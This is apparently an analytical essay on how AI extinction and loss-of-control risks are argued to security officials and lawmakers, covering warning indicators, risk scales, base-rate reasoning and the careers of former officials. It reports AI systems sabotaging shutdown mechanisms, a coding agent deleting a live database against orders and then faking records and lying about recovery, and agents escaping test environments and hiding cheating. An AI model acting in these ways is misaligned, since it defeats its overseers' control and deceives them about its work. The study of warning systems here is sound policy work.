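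Beall's later career is relevant to the claim that reputational damage spreads to associates. Six months after Beall signed, Steven Kelly, the retired FBI agent, traveled to China with him, and they published an account of the trip under both names. Kelly evidently didn't think the association would ruin him, but he works on loss of control himself, so he is more forgiving than most colleagues.

### The British briefings

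The campaign group ControlAI deliberately used the word "extinction". Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, one of its advisers briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, split roughly equally among MPs, members of the House of Lords and members of the devolved legislatures. People had told the group that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded. By its own count, one in three of the parliamentarians it met publicly backed a campaign statement that acknowledged extinction risk and called for regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

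The adviser had found that saying "AI poses an extinction risk" only prompted the question "How so?" It worked better to show the parliamentarian a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and to let them read the list of signers, who included Nobel laureates and the heads of the leading AI companies. When someone objected that the companies were trying to attract investment, the adviser pointed to scientists with nothing to sell and to employees who had given up valuable shares so they could speak.

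ControlAI's results count against a strong version of the first claim, since roughly two dozen politicians were willing to put their names to a statement that mentions extinction. But they had agreed to meet a campaign group, and nobody briefed a similar set of politicians without mentioning extinction, so a milder pitch might have persuaded half of them. Politicians also risk little by supporting a statement, while an official who endorses a threat assessment may have to defend it to a superior and find money for it.

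### Experiments on students and the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 members of the public in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against AI researcher Marcus's (2026) complaint in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant talk of the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse. It also suggests, less directly, that an alarming claim about AI doesn't automatically discredit other claims about it.

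*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey questions before and after the event.

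The average estimate of the risk rose by only six points, and 61 percent of the audience gave the same answer both times. The median rose more, from around 50 percent to around 70, but the answers came in wide bands, so a few people moving up one band could shift it by 20 points. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

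If security professionals followed the same pattern, a colonel who had never heard the argument might be fairly easy to persuade, while the practitioners in the 2026 survey, nearly all of whom already worked on AI policy, would hardly change their minds. Even this inference is weak. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title, and it started at 50 percent, compared with about half a percent for the typical practitioner. Kestin and Soares had also asked a broader question, which included permanent disempowerment and told people to assume that the companies faced little outside interference. They had no comparison group, and Soares was assessing his own talk.

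The main difficulty is that neither study measured whether the audience trusted the speaker afterward. Somebody can leave a lecture more worried about AI and still think the lecturer is a crank. Members of the public also don't decide whether to invite the lecturer back or read the next memo from the lecturer's office, and those are the decisions that damage to the lecturer's reputation would affect.

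### Message, messenger, policy or timing

The word "extinction" is only one possible reason a warning fails in Washington. The Politico article suggests many others, as its sources complained about group houses, polyamory, elite degrees and billionaire money, none of which is evidence of how dangerous AI is. Mullen and Rice signed a statement with a more drastic request than most effective altruists were making in 2023, but Mullen is a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs and is unlikely to be accused of belonging to a cult.

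Coxon's case complicates this explanation. He left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. According to Marcus, people spread false claims about how long he had worked there and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Some criticism of people who give warnings may really come from dislike of the warning, since listeners can always find some fault with the person giving it.

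Anthropic was also suspected of self-interest because it was about to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, who chairs the president's science and technology council, wanted the sale paused until the claims made by Coxon, an Anthropic employee, were investigated. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach".

The policy attached to a warning is a better supported explanation. Warnings get policymakers' attention, but they lose interest when the request is missing or unacceptable. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico that the movement had trouble "getting through" because its members asked for huge changes instead of "modest, concrete things". An anonymous AI and biosecurity researcher said that scary hyperbole can impress a policymaker for two meetings, but that the issue "falls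 off their mind" if nobody proposes something to do about it. This explanation fits the objections that senators made to a pause after the summer's incidents. It also fits the position of Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican, who wrote in September that "we need AI to flourish" and had joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in proposing that every AI system have a switch that lets people turn it off.

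Lieu's change of position is the best evidence that timing matters. In November 2023 a researcher from the Future of Life Institute cornered him after a film screening on Capitol Hill and urged him to restrict the release of AI models. He was noncommittal, and told Politico shortly afterward that he wasn't sure AI posed threats of that size. Less than three years later he was one of the most active House Democrats on AI regulation. Extinction warnings had been available to him the whole time, but models had since become far more capable, and some had broken out of their test environments, which Coxon said helped spur his own decision to speak. In November 2026 Defense One, a trade publication for the military, ran Croxton's (2026) *‘I was seriously wrong’*, whose headline gave experts' view that superintelligence could arrive the following year.

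Better timing doesn't persuade everyone. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall interviewed Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, who thought the recent break-ins were generally security incidents and that better security practice was the more achievable place to start. But he conceded that alignment looked much harder than his own work. The month before, his company and Anthropic had both signed an open letter on cyberdefense. Security specialists can evidently disagree with people who fear extinction and still work with them, at least on shared goals.

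Policy and timing are the best supported of the four explanations. None of these accounts describes a speaker who had officials' trust, made a modest request, and lost that trust after mentioning extinction. Such a case would isolate the effect of the message.

### Whether to say it

People who believe that AI could kill everyone have to decide whether to tell an official who may think less of them for it. The practical argument for keeping quiet is that officials can support testing models before release or planning for emergencies without believing that AI could kill everyone, so mentioning extinction only gives them a reason to refuse. The belief is also contested, so a speaker who leaves out a personal estimate isn't hiding an established fact. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Kestin and Soares, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment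 was 5 percent.

Anthropic's response that week partly took this approach. Asked about its researchers' warnings, a spokesperson promised to keep testing for dangerous abilities "in areas like cybersecurity and biology", which are the dangers officials already recognize.

Staying silent about extinction risk can also damage a speaker's credibility. Officials can look up what a speaker has written elsewhere, and after September 2026 most of them know what some AI researchers believe. Reticence had already backfired in 2024, when the Daily Beast treated people's reluctance to call themselves effective altruists as a further sign of infiltration. An official who learns that the person briefing them on water utilities for a year expected the end of the world may reasonably wonder what else the briefer left out. That suspicion could fall on the briefer's colleagues more easily than the belief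 itself would have.

Milder arguments also lead to milder or different policies. Anthropic's demonstration of its model's hacking ability led officials to seek the model for their own agencies. A speaker who thinks development must slow down can't make the case for that by talking only about hackers, and will eventually have to explain why the request goes further than the argument.

These objections apply more to hiding the risk of extinction than to emphasizing other dangers. Choosing which danger to describe first is ordinary courtesy to a busy audience. A speaker can spend most of a briefing on accidents and still answer honestly when an official asks how bad AI could get. But a speaker who answers that question by describing only power cuts misleads the official, even if the description is accurate.

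The candid answer can also use terms that intelligence analysts use themselves. Someone who puts extinction at 10 percent could tell an analyst that it is very unlikely and, in a separate sentence, that their confidence in that judgment is low. The analyst may still think the number is far too high, but she can ask what evidence would change it.

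## Advanced AI as a problem of surprise and warning

Some researchers talk to officials about preparing for advanced AI rather than about the probability of extinction, because an official can support planning without believing any particular forecast of when advanced AI will come or what it will do. An intelligence analyst who thinks the estimates of extinction are far too high may still agree that her government would be unprepared if she were wrong. These researchers say that very capable AI might arrive suddenly, from an American company that had told officials little or from a rival that had hidden its progress. Governments have often failed to prepare for sudden shifts even when there were warning signs.

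National security professionals call such an event a strategic surprise, meaning a major shift in threat or power that a government fails to expect or prepare for in time. Many of them work for agencies created in response to one. Congress created the CIA in 1947 partly to prevent another Pearl Harbor, and the Department of Homeland Security and the ODNI after the September 11 attacks. In both cases, the government had relevant information beforehand. On the morning of December 7, 1941, Army radar operators in Hawaii detected the approaching Japanese planes, but an officer who was expecting American bombers told them not to worry. A month before September 11, President Bush's daily intelligence brief included an item titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US".

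The argument also saves time in meetings. A speaker who predicts AGI by 2030 may spend the whole hour defending the date, while one who asks what the office would do if AGI came can move on to plans. But officials still need a rough idea of the odds to rank advanced AI against a pandemic or a war over Taiwan. Someone who is certain that AGI is impossible has no reason to prepare for it, and an office that prepared for every conceivable surprise would run out of money. The argument is therefore better at persuading officials to plan for a risk than at persuading them to put it first.

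### RAND's five problems

On March 25, 2025, Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, put a question to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. He asked what the government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, drew on a paper that he and his colleague Joel Predd had published the month before. He conceded that the pace of progress was "uncertain and hotly debated", but thought AGI plausible enough, and its consequences large enough, that the national security community should plan for it. He listed five problems:

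- Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to strike back in kind.
- Systemic shifts: AGI might change what makes a military strong, for example by making forces easier to find than to hide. The countries that adopt it best might gain more than the country that invents it.
- Empowered nonexperts: AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" to people who want to build dangerous weapons.
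- Artificial entities: an AGI might act independently, pursue goals its makers didn't intend and resist being turned off.
- Instability: the race to build AGI might itself start a conflict.

Loss of control is fourth on the list, and a defense planner who finds it far-fetched can still work on the other four problems. This makes it easier for officials to bring up loss of control without endorsing the idea, but also easier for them to skip it. According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk that June, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse. For instance, a country that hurries to get a wonder weapon before its rival adds to the instability.

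In a video about the testimony, Mitre asked the government to understand the current technology, experiment with its military uses, and prepare for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead. He said this was difficult partly because the government doesn't build the technology. During the Cold War, new Soviet weapons could surprise American officials, but new American ones rarely did because the officials had ordered them. Now a company in San Francisco can surprise them, as Anthropic did with Mythos a little over a year after Mitre testified.

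*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025), published that July in *Foreign Affairs*, makes the fullest appeal to history. It describes how events overturned the plans of three presidents. George W. Bush meant to reduce America's commitments abroad until the September 11 attacks. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions there drew him back. Joe Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Russia, and then Russia invaded Ukraine. Chorev and Predd argue that in each case policymakers could see many of the trends but mostly failed to plan for the hardest ways they might play out. They want leaders to plan for the hardest outcomes from AI, whether they are "bullish or bearish" about it.

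Past surprises give a president good reason to expect interruptions. They are weaker evidence about AI, because lists of past surprises leave out the alarming trends that came to nothing.

In December, CNAS (2025) published a similar argument that uncertainty about AGI doesn't excuse policymakers from taking precautions against the worst outcomes. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also reported that the Ottawa workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

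Advanced AI may not arrive in a single dramatic moment that officials can prepare for. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, an essay introducing RAND's research on the subject, Mitre and Predd call the threshold for AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable" and expect advanced AI to transform economies and militaries whether or not companies have crossed it. An official who waits for an announcement of AGI could therefore wait too long. Researchers at RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* project are looking for "no regret" investments, which would be worth making even if a given danger never appeared.

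### Indications and warning, step by step

Intelligence agencies' standard method for avoiding surprise is called indications and warning. They developed it early in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Analysts name the event they fear, such as an invasion, then work backward to what the enemy would have to do first, perhaps cancel soldiers' leave, move fuel forward and set up field hospitals. Satellite operators and spies use this list of indicators to know what to look for.

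When a satellite photographs a new field hospital near the border, analysts have an indication, which is evidence that one of the listed steps is happening. They judge how alarming it is in light of the other evidence and warn the people who can act. Ideally, those people have already decided what they will do at each stage.

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) adapted this method to loss of control of AI. It had held four closed meetings with people from AI companies, safety organizations and universities. Participants said that researchers at the AI companies were absorbed in the details of the problem, while policymakers often had no clear idea what it was. A format that security officials already use might help the two groups talk.

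IST lists seven indicators: scheming (appearing to share people's goals while secretly pursuing others), manipulation, deception, resistance to shutdown or correction, taking resources without permission, pursuing a goal that only resembled the intended one during training, and gradual drift from intended behavior. It reports that researchers or users have already seen all seven. In one set of experiments by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions made sabotage less common, but some models still did it.

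The American military defines an indicator as information about an adversary's intention or capability. IST replaced the adversary with the behavior of an AI system, so an analyst can use the list without deciding whether a machine has intentions. An army can't invade without moving fuel, so fuel is a reliable thing to watch, but nobody knows which steps, if any, an AI system would have to take before it escaped control. IST's indicators are mostly worrying behaviors that researchers have already noticed or predicted, and a real loss of control might not involve them. IST acknowledges that AI could escape control in ways nobody has foreseen.

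IST also proposes a color-coded scale, partly modeled on Britain's terrorism threat levels and the American military's DEFCON system.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, white | No indications anywhere |
| 1, green | Indications only in research and controlled tests |
| 2, yellow | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3, orange | Consistent patterns across many real uses |
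| 4, red | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, black | Control mechanisms have failed and corrections don't work |

The levels are hard to apply even to IST's own examples. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after people had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage and falsely claimed nobody could restore the data. IST calls this an isolated case that people quickly contained, which suggests level 2. But IST also finds indicators of deception, self-preservation and scheming in it, and the harm was measurable, which suggests level 4. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, five months after IST published the scale, is also hard to classify. It began in a controlled test, as at level 1, but the agents tried to hide their cheating and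 the victim was a real company.

IST doesn't say which level applied in February. Its scale describes evidence but doesn't specify who sets the level or what anyone must do when it changes. IST warns that by level 4 the systems might already be in wide use, and that they might act too fast for people to contain them.

### How much one sign should change an official's mind

A sign is useful only if it appears more often when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials see a 10 percent chance that a widely used AI system is hiding a dangerous goal. Their test flags 80 percent of dangerous systems, but also 20 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100 such systems, it would flag 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. About 31 percent of the flagged systems, 8 of 26, would be dangerous.

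The flag triples the probability, yet the system is still probably harmless. In the vocabulary that the ODNI prescribes, the danger has gone from "very unlikely" to "unlikely", and a minister who reads only that word may conclude that nothing has happened. If a second, independent test also raises a flag, the probability rises to 64 percent, or "likely". (If the second test tends to make the same mistakes as the first, it adds much less.)

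Whether a 31 percent chance of danger is enough to act on depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Suppose missing a real danger would do 100 units of harm, and any of three responses would prevent that harm. A response is worthwhile when the chance of danger times 100 exceeds the chance of a false alarm times the harm that responding to a false alarm would do.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Worthwhile above | Before any test (10 percent) | After one flag (31 percent) | After two flags (64 percent) |
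|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the system's permissions for a week | 1 | 1 percent | Act | Act | Act |
| Withdraw the model for a month | 20 | 17 percent | Wait | Act | Act |
| Shut down every data center that runs it | 60 | 38 percent | Wait | Wait | Act |

Restricting permissions is worthwhile before any warning sign appears, so it is close to what RAND calls a "no regret" investment. The sign matters most for the middle response. Officials could agree on such a table before a crisis so that they wouldn't have to argue about it for the first time during one.

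Attacking Chinese data centers over a false alarm could do as much harm as the danger itself, so officials would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the danger was real. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would be good enough to justify a war.

IST writes that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a security priority. That follows if missing the danger would be at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is easy to believe if the response is more research and monitoring, but harder to believe if the response is stopping AI development. A speaker who says "even 5 percent" should therefore say which response the 5 percent is meant to justify.

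The test is the weak point. Nobody knows how often IST's indicators appear in systems that would never do serious harm, and some may be common, since all seven have already appeared. If the test flagged 70 percent of harmless systems instead of 20, a flag would raise the probability that a system is dangerous only from 10 percent to 11. Systems that hide their aims would make the absence of a flag less informative. With the original test, the absence of a flag would lower the probability from 10 percent to about 3, but if dangerous systems usually recognized the test and triggered it only 30 percent of the time, the probability would fall only to about 9.

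### Whether warning would come, and what would follow

Practitioners disagree about whether reliable signs would precede an AGI-like system. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked them in 2026, 39 percent were confident that such signs would appear and 39 percent were skeptical. Only 5 percent were very confident.

This question was about the arrival of AGI, not loss of control. Shanahan and Reiner go beyond it when they say in the survey's foreword that the community can't agree on whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. Someone could expect plenty of warning before AGI arrives, because companies advertise their progress, but none before a particular system escapes control.

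The survey's finding that no procedure exists for acting on a warning sign comes from written comments, and the researchers don't say how many people made the point. One respondent described "little to no legal frameworks or guidelines for use". A question that every respondent saw gives the finding some support. Asked to name the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 48 percent chose legal and regulatory frameworks and 38 percent chose coordination between government and companies. Only speed of response ranked higher. Players in Smith and colleagues' exercises also said the country hadn't done the thinking needed for a response plan.

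Shanahan and Reiner think this is the more serious failure. They cite Andrew Marshall, who spent four decades arguing that the worst strategic error is to misjudge your own institution's capacity to adapt, rather than an adversary's capability. Defense planners revere Marshall, so citing him will probably carry weight with them. One respondent made the same complaint more bluntly: "They think they have time to act, react, and plan."

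Some people outside government have tried to prepare on their own. *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy*, a 2026 memo posted on LessWrong, urged people in AI policy to write detailed plans for the moment when AI suddenly becomes the most important issue in the world, as Covid-19 did in early 2020. The memo reports secondhand that some people found such planning very helpful in responding to the Hugging Face incident, but this does not show whether any agency did the same.

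### Noise, inaction and false alarms

Historians of intelligence have several reasons to doubt that warning systems work as intended. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter showed that American officials had many signals of a Japanese attack, but that these were mixed with much irrelevant and misleading information, which she called noise. The signals became obvious only after the attack, when people knew which ones to look for.

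Warning signs about AI are hard to pick out. Officials hear about new models every few weeks from companies selling products and critics promoting causes, and nearly every announcement describes something unprecedented. Even OpenAI was slow to recognize the signs in its own agents' behavior. A list of indicators tells people what to look for, but a longer list also produces more reports to read.

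The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that in the best-known intelligence failures, leaders had usually been warned but disbelieved the warning, waited for better evidence or feared that a response would provoke the enemy. He concluded that some failures are inevitable. If he is right, detecting dangerous AI behavior earlier would do little good unless somebody had the authority and the will to respond. His argument is an objection to relying on warning, but it supports deciding on responses in advance and taking precautions, such as backup systems, that work even when nobody heeds the warning.

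Repeated false alarms make leaders slower to respond. In May 1973 Israel mobilized at considerable expense against an Egyptian attack that didn't come. When Egyptian troops massed again that autumn, Israeli intelligence judged war unlikely almost until Egypt and Syria attacked in October. The US government's color-coded terrorism alert system, which ran from 2002 to 2011, lost its meaning because it never fell below yellow, the middle of its five colors. A scale for loss of control of AI would soon lose its meaning too if routine cases of chatbots lying kept it at yellow.

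*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) bears on how well officials would judge such signs. It draws on 63,130 judgments from 1,894 national security officials, most of them students at military colleges in the United States, Canada and Europe. The officials estimated the chances that statements about international affairs were true, such as the claim that NATO members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true only 57 percent of the time. Ninety-six percent of the officials would have scored better if they had made every estimate less certain.

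They were also more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), a university news article, describes how Friedman tested this. He asked half of a group for the chances that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more. Without a bias toward agreeing, the two halves' average answers should add up to about 100 percent. Officials tended to think that whichever statement they saw was true.

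An official with this habit could be too quick to believe a report titled "AI system may be scheming." Friedman recommends that analysts always consider several hypotheses, so the report should also say how likely it is that the test was badly designed or that a person directed the behavior. Two minutes of training, which showed officials data on how overconfident people tend to be, significantly improved their judgments.

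Overconfidence also affects officials who dismiss the danger. Statements that Friedman's participants gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Officials who feel 90 percent sure that AGI won't arrive this decade might therefore be wrong far more than 10 percent of the time. This supports the argument for preparing without relying on any forecast, including a reassuring one.

The study measured quick answers to survey questions, not finished intelligence work, and careful analysts may do better. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found the analysts underconfident. A warning about AI would probably be judged both by an analyst who spent a week on it and by an official who had five minutes.

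### Which worst case

"Assume the worst" can justify racing as easily as caution, because people disagree about what the worst is. Officials who most fear that China will get AGI first will want to build it faster, while those who most fear losing control will want to slow down. Chorev and Predd leave room for both responses, since they want practical steps that reduce risks and "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness". Hegseth was also planning for a worst case when he told the Pentagon that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment.

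Congress's main response so far has been to create an AI Futures Steering Committee at the Pentagon, through its defense act for the 2026 fiscal year. The committee sounds like the planning body that Mitre wanted, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues group it with the administration's efforts to remove barriers to adopting AI. Some of their respondents emphasized winning the competition, while others would move resources into "'arms control' measures" even if American AI became less capable as a result.

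Worst-case planning can also help bring about what the planners fear. Mitre warned the senators that governments will react to what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true, and that a misjudgment could lead to an arms buildup or a preemptive attack. One precedent is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American officials and politicians believed the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. By the time satellite photographs showed it had only a handful, the United States was well into a large buildup, and the Soviets spent the next decade catching up.

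In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) seem to recognize the problem. They want to turn a polarized debate into concrete strategies, including security arrangements that keep relations between rival countries reasonably stable.

A planner can reduce the ambiguity by checking whether each precaution would help both if China got ahead and if an American model escaped control. The AI analysts and secure communications that RAND's players wanted would be useful in both cases. Skipping tests to deploy a model sooner might help against China, but it would make losing control of the model more likely.

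## What drew former officials into AI risk work

An official can agree to plan for a surprise from AI and stay in the same job. A few former officials have gone further and made AI's dangers part of their work, which is the most demanding of the three senses of being persuaded. Five of them have described in public what worries them, though not always when the worry began:

- Jason Matheny, who directed the intelligence research agency IARPA and became RAND's president in 2022
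- Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs the AI Policy Network
- Steven Kelly, the retired FBI agent at the Institute for Security and Technology
- Brad Carson, a former congressman and acting under secretary of defense who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation
- Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary

All five are American, and none was a career diplomat.

### Where the worry began

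Matheny feared catastrophe before he worked in national security. According to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), he was working on HIV prevention in India when he heard that scientists had built a polio virus in a test tube. Some of his colleagues had spent decades eradicating smallpox, and it seemed somebody might eventually rebuild it in a basement. As he read about biotechnology and risk, he kept seeing the name of Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon strategist. He emailed Marshall, who invited him to visit, and a few years later Matheny joined IARPA to work on detecting biological weapons.

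Matheny entered government because he already feared a man-made disaster, and AI came later, so he isn't an example of a security official who came around to AI risk after a good briefing. In a December 2016 interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he said that biology, cyber and AI were the areas of defense technology that worried him most (Eaves 2017). This is unusually good evidence because it was recorded at the time, six years before ChatGPT. He later started a think tank at Georgetown University on the risks of AI and other new technologies.

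Beall (2025) traces his concern to September 11, when he was a senior at a military high school. "The war on terrorism shaped who I became," he told an audience in Washington in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*. He spent a lot of time in Afghanistan and studied why the government had missed the plot. He concluded that it had lacked imagination rather than data, and he fears the same failure over AGI. He also recalls watching Xi Jinping's New Year speech from his Pentagon office in 2018 and noticing *The Master Algorithm*, a book about machine learning, on the shelf behind Xi.

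Both stories match his old jobs. ACT-IAC's *Mark Beall*, a biography from his Pentagon years, lists work on counterterrorism and great power competition. He later worked at Amazon Web Services and co-founded Gladstone AI, the firm behind the State Department's 2024 report. In March 2024 he left to start what he believed was the first super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections) for AI safety, according to VentureBeat. By May 2025 he considered AGI more important than competition with China, but he didn't say what had made it his top priority.

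Steven Kelly's talk that month moved from the military uses of AI to the Chinese army. Kelly said that China's leaders complain of "five incapables" among their untested commanders, such as being unable to judge a situation or manage the unexpected. He worried that China would rely too much on AI to make up for these weaknesses, and wondered whether Xi might "trust AI more than his own generals". He then turned to passive loss of control, in which people everywhere, including Americans, let AI do their thinking.

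Kelly drew on the writing of Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute when discussing models that defeat their safeguards, and called it "quite compelling". Aguirre argues that nobody should build AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once unless they can guarantee that they will keep it secure. Kelly didn't say when he had read this or whether it had changed his mind.

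Carson gives a broader reason. In Coruzant Technologies' *Brad Carson Podcast Transcript*, he says he saw at the Pentagon, and then as president of the University of Tulsa, how much new technologies would change the world. He didn't want AI to repeat what social media had done to young people. He co-founded his organization in late 2023 while still running the university, and left to lead it full time in May 2025. NonDoc (2025) reports that he called AI "the most important issue confronting the world today" when he announced the move. He had worked in weapons intelligence in Iraq, but his security career doesn't seem to have been the main influence. When the podcast's host asked how that career shaped his view of AI's risks, he replied that national security was one of the great applications for AI.

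Danzig's interest in dangerous technology goes back at least to his push for anthrax vaccination in the 1990s. He told ChinaTalk he was fortunate that Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, could tell reluctant officers that a vaccine against every threat was a fantasy. He has since written about AI accidents and cyberattacks, but he remains skeptical of AGI and even of superintelligence.

None of the five accounts begins with an AI system escaping control. Beall, Kelly and Carson now treat that as a major danger, Matheny has listed misaligned AI as one of several possible routes to disaster, and Danzig has mostly kept to accidents, attacks and dependence on machines. This fits the advice to lead with misuse or competition, but timing may explain much of the pattern. When Matheny read about the polio virus, or Beall saw Xi's bookshelf, researchers had no escaped AI agents to point to. The account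 of an official who changes careers in 2027 might well begin with the break-in at Hugging Face. Beall has already begun warning about rogue agents that hack companies, in Fox News' *Artificial intelligence agents could go rogue and hack companies*.

### Experts, colleagues and jobs

Several of the five put a lot of weight on who believes in the danger. In a June 2023 interview (Schneider and Hauser 2023, *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy*), Matheny said the Center for AI Safety's new statement on extinction showed "the greatest degree of unanimity that I've seen among researchers" on that risk. He added that the same researchers would disagree about when extinction might happen and whether the cause would be cyberweapons, bioweapons, disinformation or misalignment.

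In an interview, Jordan Schneider objected that Matheny of all people shouldn't defer to experts, since at IARPA he had overseen a huge forecasting tournament known for showing that ordinary people could compete with professional analysts. Matheny replied that expertise still had value, but the tournament had shown that it doesn't always come with the usual credentials and that the plain average of many people's forecasts is hard to beat. Since researchers disagreed about the details, he favored measures that would help in most scenarios, such as safety testing, better security at AI labs and caution about releasing a model's code, which a company can't take back.

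Beall also cited the beliefs of the people who build AI. He was already pointing to their bunkers in May 2025, months before he signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Bunkers are weak evidence, since rich people buy them for many reasons. Still, intelligence officers learn to ask what a source is in a position to know, so it makes sense that they would notice what AI's builders believe.

Personal contact mattered most clearly for Matheny, who got into national security through Marshall's reply to his email. Colleagues may also have influenced Beall. He was the first strategy director at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center when Jack Shanahan ran it, and both men later became involved in unofficial talks with Chinese experts. DefenseScoop's *Jack Shanahan* describes Shanahan's involvement. Both men's participation could reflect common expertise as easily as influence.

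In these accounts, the only technical demonstration that clearly changed someone's career involved the polio virus and had nothing to do with AI. None of the five credits a job offer, but people rarely do when they explain why they felt called to their work. Carson came closest to a practical reason when he wrote that his work at Tulsa had reached "a culminating point". He and Beall also helped create the organizations they went on to lead, so they needed donors more than an employer.

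### The people missing from the record

People tend to tidy up their reasons when they explain a career afterward, and these five also had audiences to persuade. In May 2025 Beall told an audience that included AI researchers and engineers that the AGI race with China could not be won, "only survived". He called for a "grand bargain" with Beijing and an AGI treaty. Less than a month later, in June, he told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that his proposals would help assure American victory. He suggested a "narrow dialogue" with China if uncontrollable AI appeared imminent, and added that he wasn't proposing to send Beijing Facebook friend requests. He presented the same plan both times, under the headings "protect, promote, prepare", so he was probably adjusting the emphasis rather than changing his mind. But the June testimony alone would make him seem much more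 hawkish on China.

The accounts also leave out officials who heard the same arguments and didn't take up AI risk work. Thousands of officials have presumably heard that China might win the AI race, and five accounts can't show what share of them that argument persuaded. Other officials never heard about AGI. Beall said that many people who worried about AGI used to think that raising the subject in Washington was dangerous, because officials might respond by speeding up the race.

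Donors also affect which officials move into AI risk work, because they decide which jobs exist. Suppose 100 officials are ready to leave government over AI. Sixty worry about China, 30 about weapons and cyberattacks, and ten about loss of control. If donors pay for ten jobs on loss of control and ten on everything else, all ten officials worried about loss of control can find work, but only one in nine of the others can. Someone who looked only at the officials who were hired would find that half worried about loss of control, and might conclude that this argument persuades officials best.

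The donors are a small group. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, among the AI safety movement's most influential donors, and says both invested early in Anthropic. Moskovitz's philanthropy, Coefficient Giving, funded Danzig's 2018 report on accidents under its former name, Open Philanthropy. Carson's organization reports receiving money from groups associated with the founders of eBay and Facebook, according to Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, calls the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

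The phrase suggests that the money produces the opinions, but the five accounts don't support that very well. Matheny was worried about AI in 2016, and Danzig was still skeptical of AGI seven years after Open Philanthropy paid for his report. It is more plausible that donors decide which people get full-time jobs working on the opinions they already hold.

A funder could learn more by asking each applicant which danger drew them to AI risk work, then asking all of them again two years later, including those who took other work.

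### The recruiter's pitch

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, has published a guide for security professionals who might move into AI. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* opens with Anthropic's Mythos model and the government's order against Fable, the version that the company released to the public, then argues that many of the worst outcomes from AI "start with security failure". It describes three kinds of work:

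- Protecting AI from attackers, who might steal a model, tamper with its training data or strip out its safeguards.
- Containing AI that pursues its own goals. The guide compares such a system to a human attacker, but one that might have wider access than any employee and act faster than people can intervene.
- Checking that companies and governments keep to agreements on AI, for example by tracking chips or by confirming what a data center is training.

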